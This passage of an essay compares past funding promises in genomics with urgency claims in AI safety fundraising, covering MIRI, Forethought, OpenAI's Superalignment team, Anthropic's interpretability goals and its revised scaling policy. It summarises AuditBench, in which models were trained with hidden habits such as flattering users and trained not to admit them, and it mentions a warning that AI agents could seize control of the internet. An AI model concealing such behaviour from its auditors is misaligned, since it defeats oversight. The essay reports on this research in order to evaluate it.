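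It is less clear that anyone broke an agreement. When participants joined, Genomics England asked for broad consent that included access for companies, so commercial research was part of the original terms. Some participants may still have thought more about the NHS name and the hope of a diagnosis than about the details. Sturdy's complaint is strongest as an objection to how officials described the arrangement, because a patient can take "the public good" to mean better treatment while a minister takes it to mean a larger biotechnology industry.

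### Failing ideas that keep their funding

Some critics of genomics think researchers have changed course too little. In July 2016 Joyner, Paneth and John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had argued that many published findings are false, wrote an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* called *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* The health care blog HC Renewal welcomed it as an attack on enthusiasts' promises of miracles.

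For decades, they argued, researchers had claimed that combining ever more detailed biology, especially genetics, with information technology would transform health care. Skeptical OB's *What should we do when underperforming big ideas* (2019) quotes their conclusion that this approach "has largely failed" and that biomedical research needed a complete re-evaluation. Their examples included gene therapy, stem-cell therapy and electronic health records. By April 2016, the American government had paid health-care providers $34 billion in incentives connected with electronic records, which people expected to support precision medicine. 1 Boring Old Man, another medical blog, says their complaint was that eight such ideas had used up research money well beyond any usefulness and become self-perpetuating.

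This fits what sociologists would expect, since a promise creates jobs and institutions that depend on it. But it is hard to tell a failed idea from a slow one. Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment that regulators approved in 2023, combines gene editing with a stem-cell transplant, so it draws on two of the ideas that Joyner and colleagues criticised in 2016. A funder who had given up on both ideas then might have made a mistake, although one expensive treatment does not show that the decades of funding were good value.

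Geneticists also answered that they had changed their aim because of what they had learned. Sturdy says supporters of GWAS played down their earlier hopes of predicting disease and presented the method as a way to understand its biology, which might still lead to prevention or better treatment. Drug companies' growing use of GWAS partly supports this answer. But a funder who paid for prediction was entitled to ask whether the new aim was worth the same money. Scientists can nearly always say that they have learned something, so the answer would be more convincing if they also said what result would make them stop.

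Entrenchment and drift are different problems, though a vague promise can protect a programme from criticism in either case. Suppose a foundation pays an institute to reduce deaths from heart disease, and the institute spends ten years trying to develop a genetic test without success. If it keeps working on the test because its staff depend on the money, it has become entrenched. If it uses the money to build a database for studying human ancestry, and says this will one day help patients with heart disease, it has drifted. If it drops the test and starts trials of blood-pressure drugs, it has changed its method but kept its purpose, which is what the foundation should want.

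A rule against changing course would prevent some drift but would make entrenchment worse. The Human Brain Project would probably have wasted more money if it had kept trying to simulate a whole brain instead of building EBRAINS. A funder can require a programme to get approval before changing its purpose, as in effect happened in 2020 when California voters approved a wider remit for the state's stem-cell agency.

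The genome planners' 50-cent rule dealt with both problems fairly well. Everyone knew what had to happen before large-scale sequencing could begin, and researchers were free to try different methods of getting there. A funder could have done something similar for GWAS in 2005 by agreeing to stop paying for risk prediction if the first few large studies found nothing that doctors could use. Geneticists could then have applied for money to look for drug targets instead.

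## Urgency claims in AI safety fundraising

AI safety work aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who do it raise money mainly by warning of a disaster, whereas the backers of genomics mainly promised benefits. Many of them expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. The urgency claim is that this might happen within a few years, so donors have to give soon or their money will come too late.

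The claim that AI safety work urgently needs funding depends on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive and a judgement of how dangerous it will be. Fundraisers who make this claim also promise, often implicitly, that the money would reduce the danger. They can be right about the timing and the danger and still overpromise what the money would achieve.

### Charities and grantmakers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, spent about two decades on technical research before it turned to warning about superintelligence. In December 2025 it launched its first fundraiser in six years, asking for $6 million by midnight on 31 December. It wrote that the next few years might be "an especially important window of opportunity" (MIRI, 2025).

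MIRI set its fundraising target through ordinary budgeting. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted enough to cover two years, so it needed another $6 million. Any donor who read these figures could see that MIRI was not about to close.

A grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supplied a second reason to hurry. It had offered to match the first $1.6 million that donors gave before the end of the year. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the money arrived like this:

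| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations before 25 December | $0.51 million |
| Donations from 25 December, apart from the 31st | $0.71 million |
| Donations on 31 December | $0.58 million |
| Matching grant | $1.6 million |
| Two further donors in early 2026 | $12.9 million |

Donors gave 71 per cent of their $1.8 million from Christmas Day onwards, so the deadline probably helped. But those days are also the end of the American tax year, when charities of all kinds receive many of their gifts. The figures don't show how much of the giving was due to fear of AI rather than a matching offer or a tax deduction. Most of the money came after the deadline, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

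A year before its 2025 appeal, MIRI cancelled a planned fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves, and told supporters that it was not in urgent need of funds. Its leaders already believed that superintelligence would be lethal, yet they did not claim that the charity needed money at once. Their restraint makes the later appeal more credible.

Forethought, a charity that studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligence, gave a more practical reason for speed. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million, although the charity could already pay for its existing work until mid-December 2026. Forethought was hiring, and without more money it might have to turn away good researchers. A donor could check that claim within months, and it didn't depend on when superintelligence would arrive.

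Urgency affects grantmakers differently because they have money to give. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, said it planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research within five months. Spending quickly makes sense if time is short, but it leaves less time to check what applicants promise. The grants and appeals don't show whether expecting advanced AI soon makes people give more. A charity could test this by leaving the forecasts out of the appeal it sends to half its supporters.

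### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, sought money on a much larger scale. Former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, with safety as a central aim. In late October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value at more than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion already on hand, about 16,000 times what MIRI planned to spend in 2026.

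Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages. SpaceX, a rival, devoted 38 pages to its own risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

These warnings reflect disclosure law rather than an appeal for safety money. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to list every risk, but it also had a commercial reason not to dwell on the worst ones. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thought the filing mentioned human extinction only briefly and played the danger down.

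The urgency in the prospectus was mostly about competition. Mowshowitz read it as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used its AI to build better AI. David Hsu, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to "fund a race" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. The founders also presented Anthropic as a way to avoid AI's dangers. But people usually buy shares to make a profit, so even strong demand would not show that the safety argument had persuaded anyone.

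### OpenAI's four-year plan

A research deadline is easier to check than a warning. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years and 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher there, were to lead it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

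OpenAI was recruiting researchers rather than asking for donations. Still, someone deciding whether to join needed to know what the team would receive, just as a donor wants to know what a charity will do.

The field calls this problem alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have many copies of it do most of the work. One obstacle was that people would have to train systems more capable than themselves. The team studied this by using a weak model, GPT-2, to supervise a much stronger one, GPT-4. In December 2023 it reported that the stronger model often did better than its supervisor and, on language tasks, could come close to the level of GPT-3.5, an intermediate model. GPT-4 still fell short of what it could do with good supervision.

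Five months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised computing power.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. In the same announcement, OpenAI offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023 and reached 1,000 by 2027, it would have owed the team 20 units, or 2 per cent of the total. A casual reader would probably have expected 200. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had, so outsiders could not have checked either figure.

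OpenAI controlled its own computers, so if Fortune's sources were right, it broke a commitment. But nobody could guarantee the research goal, and its deadline has not yet arrived. OpenAI admitted at the time that success was uncertain, but it gave no evidence that four years would be enough. The date seems to have come from its belief that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so it reflected when a solution would be needed rather than how long it would take to find. Francis Collins, by contrast, had based his date for the draft genome on the output of the sequencing centres.

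The idea behind the plan has outlasted the team. In 2026 an entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. By then Leike had worked at Anthropic for about two years. The agents are close to the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted, but they were working on a single, well-defined problem, and their success does not show that they could make a superintelligence safe.

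### Interpretability by 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a similar deadline in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability research tries to work out why an AI model did something by studying the calculations inside it. Even the model's developers often can't say why, because they train it on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line.

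His forecast in the same essay was less optimistic. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability reliably diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, interpretability would probably come too late. He seems to have chosen his 2027 deadline, as OpenAI chose its four-year one, based on when people would need the result.

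That does not make the goal an overpromise, since Amodei called it a goal and gave the longer forecast a few paragraphs earlier. But someone who saw only the 2027 date would be much more optimistic. He also cited the urgency in arguing for several policies, including limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He thought a lead of one or two years could give interpretability time to mature. The limits would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, though Amodei argued that they were a good idea in any case.

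The 2027 goal is hard to test because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Forty discovered problems would be most of the total if a model had 50, but only a fifth if it had 200. One solution is to plant problems deliberately, so the total is known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of an openly available model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained it not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

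The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent by giving the model many different pieces of text to continue, in the hope that it would accidentally reveal something. This was not an interpretability tool. Five tools that examined the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. One of these five, meant to steer the model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22 per cent.

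The test probably understates what a well-equipped company could do, since the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models with a limited budget. It may also overstate it, because tools that find planted habits may not find problems that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns. Even so, a 58 per cent success rate with ten guesses falls short of reliable detection.

In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability methods. It called these methods an important part of its alignment assessments, but did not say that they could detect most problems. The company may have until the end of 2027 to reach that goal, depending on what Amodei meant by "by 2027".

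Some researchers doubt that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI systems. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the common argument that interpretability offers a realistic route to such safeguards. Its author once held the view he criticises, and he concedes that Amodei did not make the strongest version of it.

### When powerful AI will arrive

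A forecast of fast AI progress needs to be tested separately from safety plans, because it can be right even if every plan fails. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. When the group graded the scenario in early 2026, it found that measured progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted.

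The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, got a much later answer in 2026. It asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century.

Part of the difference comes from that demanding definition, since AI could transform scientific research long before it surpassed people in every office job. *AI 2027* has predicted faster progress than has occurred, by its own authors' count, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

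Whether a donor should give now or wait depends heavily on when she expects powerful AI to arrive. If she invests $10 million at 5 per cent, she can give $10.5 million next year, but powerful AI might arrive in the meantime and make the gift useless. Waiting is better only if the chance of that is below about 5 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, a median arrival date of 2050 implies about 3 per cent a year, and a median of 2030 about 16 per cent. A donor who accepts 2050 could reasonably wait, while one who expects 2030 should give now. This calculation ignores that early research can make later research more productive, which favours giving now in either case.

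Company leaders often put dates on their warnings but not probabilities. According to Boston 25 News, Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents directed by an AI could seize control of the whole internet, and that this might be possible in six months to a year. In its roadmap, Anthropic called it "plausible" that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams in some fields as soon as early 2027. These dated statements are more useful than President Clinton's undated forecast of cures. But the words "could" and "plausible" mean that the speaker can't be proved wrong whatever happens, much as "could potentially" did for California's stem-cell campaigners.

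### How a warning differs from a promised cure

A small chance of a very large loss can justify spending money to reduce it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and a project would remove one-thousandth of that risk. The project would save an average of 0.02 × 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $200 million, so it would be a bargain at $10 million. This reasoning is less useful for defending a promise of cures, because people usually expect a cure and would feel cheated by a 2 per cent chance of one.

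The calculation also shows where a warning can go wrong. If the same project removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would be worth $2 million, and a donor who paid $10 million for it would have wasted most of the money, even though the disaster was just as likely and just as terrible. Fundraisers usually say much more about the size of the danger than about how far their own work would reduce it, and they are most likely to overpromise about the reduction. Daniel Koshland made a similar leap in his 1989 editorial, from the suffering that mental illness causes to the value of the genome project.

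Successful warnings are also harder to recognise than successful cures, because an averted disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Programmers spent years fixing the date faults that threatened computers on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. If governments stopped companies from building superintelligence and nothing terrible followed, supporters would credit the ban and sceptics would call it a waste. It is therefore unfair to count a warning as a failed forecast just because the harm did not occur.

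People who issue warnings have an excuse that people who promise cures do not. MIRI's central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its leaders wrote that they were "not exaggerating for effect". Nobody can test this claim directly without taking the risk. If companies take longer than expected to build superintelligence, the claim remains unresolved, like the promise to transform medicine.

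The fair test is again whether the speakers' evidence supported their claims, and MIRI is more certain than most other researchers think the evidence justifies. A more modest claim would have been easier to defend and would still have justified an appeal, since a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die would be reason enough to spend a great deal on prevention.

The usual reason economists give for expecting exaggeration is that promises are tested long after the money is awarded. This applies only partly to urgency claims, because a claim that AI will be dangerous by 2027 will be tested much sooner than a promise of a cure in 20 years. False alarms are also damaging, and some people in AI safety worry about them. But a forecaster who is right about extinction will not survive to get credit for it, so almost all the feedback comes from being wrong or early. That could lead careful people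 to understate a danger they take seriously.

### Whether urgency excused building powerful AI

An organisation that believes time is short may feel obliged to change course. MIRI kept its purpose but gave up most of its technical research because its leaders concluded that technical work would not be ready in time. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI described the change, which let donors who disagreed decline to give, and admitted that it did not know how many past funders would support the new work. Of about 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62 per cent of the donations.

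Anthropic faces a more serious charge, that urgency gave people who feared powerful AI a reason to build it. Anthropic answers that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part. Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A company with leading models can study their dangers at first hand and show other companies that safeguards are practical. It may also have more influence on laws. There is some evidence for this. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and that regulations in California, New York and the European Union drew on such frameworks.

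A problem with this argument is that every competitor can use it. If five companies each conclude that stopping alone would change nothing, none of them will stop, even if all five would prefer to go more slowly. Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so neither the company nor its critics can show whether its models have made the world safer or more dangerous overall.

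For some years Anthropic could point to a limit on its own conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. On Williams and Freund's account, the main changes were these:

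| Subject | Earlier policy | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Anthropic would need it for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards | In force | Still in force |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

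In 2023 Anthropic's old commitment already let the company loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency. A year later the company widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, gave the fullest defence of the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that it does no good for responsible companies to slow down alone while others continue. He also thought the old policy had begun to distort the company's work. The next level of security would have meant protecting models from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause of several years. Staff had to choose between long shots and small improvements that would not meet the standard.

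In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". He thinks a company that paused there would probably look as if it were "crying wolf", and would persuade nobody else to stop.

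Karnofsky may be right about how other people would react. But under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to show that its models were safe enough before it went ahead. By his reasoning, a pause would be worthwhile only after strong evidence of danger, which might not arrive until serious harm had occurred. He does not rule out a future pause to sound the alarm, but he gives no test for when one would be right.

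He believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models more resistant to weapons-related misuse than they would otherwise have been, because many departments had to work towards the same published standard. This is good evidence that a specific commitment can change what a company does, although he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Critics cared less about the new policy's merits than about whether anyone could trust the next one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examined how far Anthropic had broken promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's article asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. The question was fair, because critics who want credit for their predictions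 need dated records as much as fundraisers do.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later accepted much of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought admitting this was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. But they still believed that dropping the commitment made the release of dangerously risky models more likely. They also argued that a company that blames competition for its choices should campaign harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

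The case against Anthropic is mixed under the four conditions for licensed drift. It has trained large models since its early days, so building them is not a change of purpose. Dropping the pause commitment was a change, and Anthropic defended it by citing the urgency of the race. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone, Futurism reported. Anthropic's reputation for safety had plausibly helped it attract money and staff, but this is impossible to measure. The hardest condition to meet is that a narrower promise would have made the change more difficult. The old policy was already fairly narrow, and because of it Anthropic had to explain itself in public and lost some trust, but the policy did not prevent the change.

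The roadmap gives outsiders something new to check, although Anthropic assesses its own progress. In its update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met one goal more than two months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic also said in October that it had broadly met a security target, which it had earlier moved from May to September. It retired its main alignment goal while it considers a replacement, and admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

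One of Anthropic's latest goals is to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or to explain by then why it decided not to. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.
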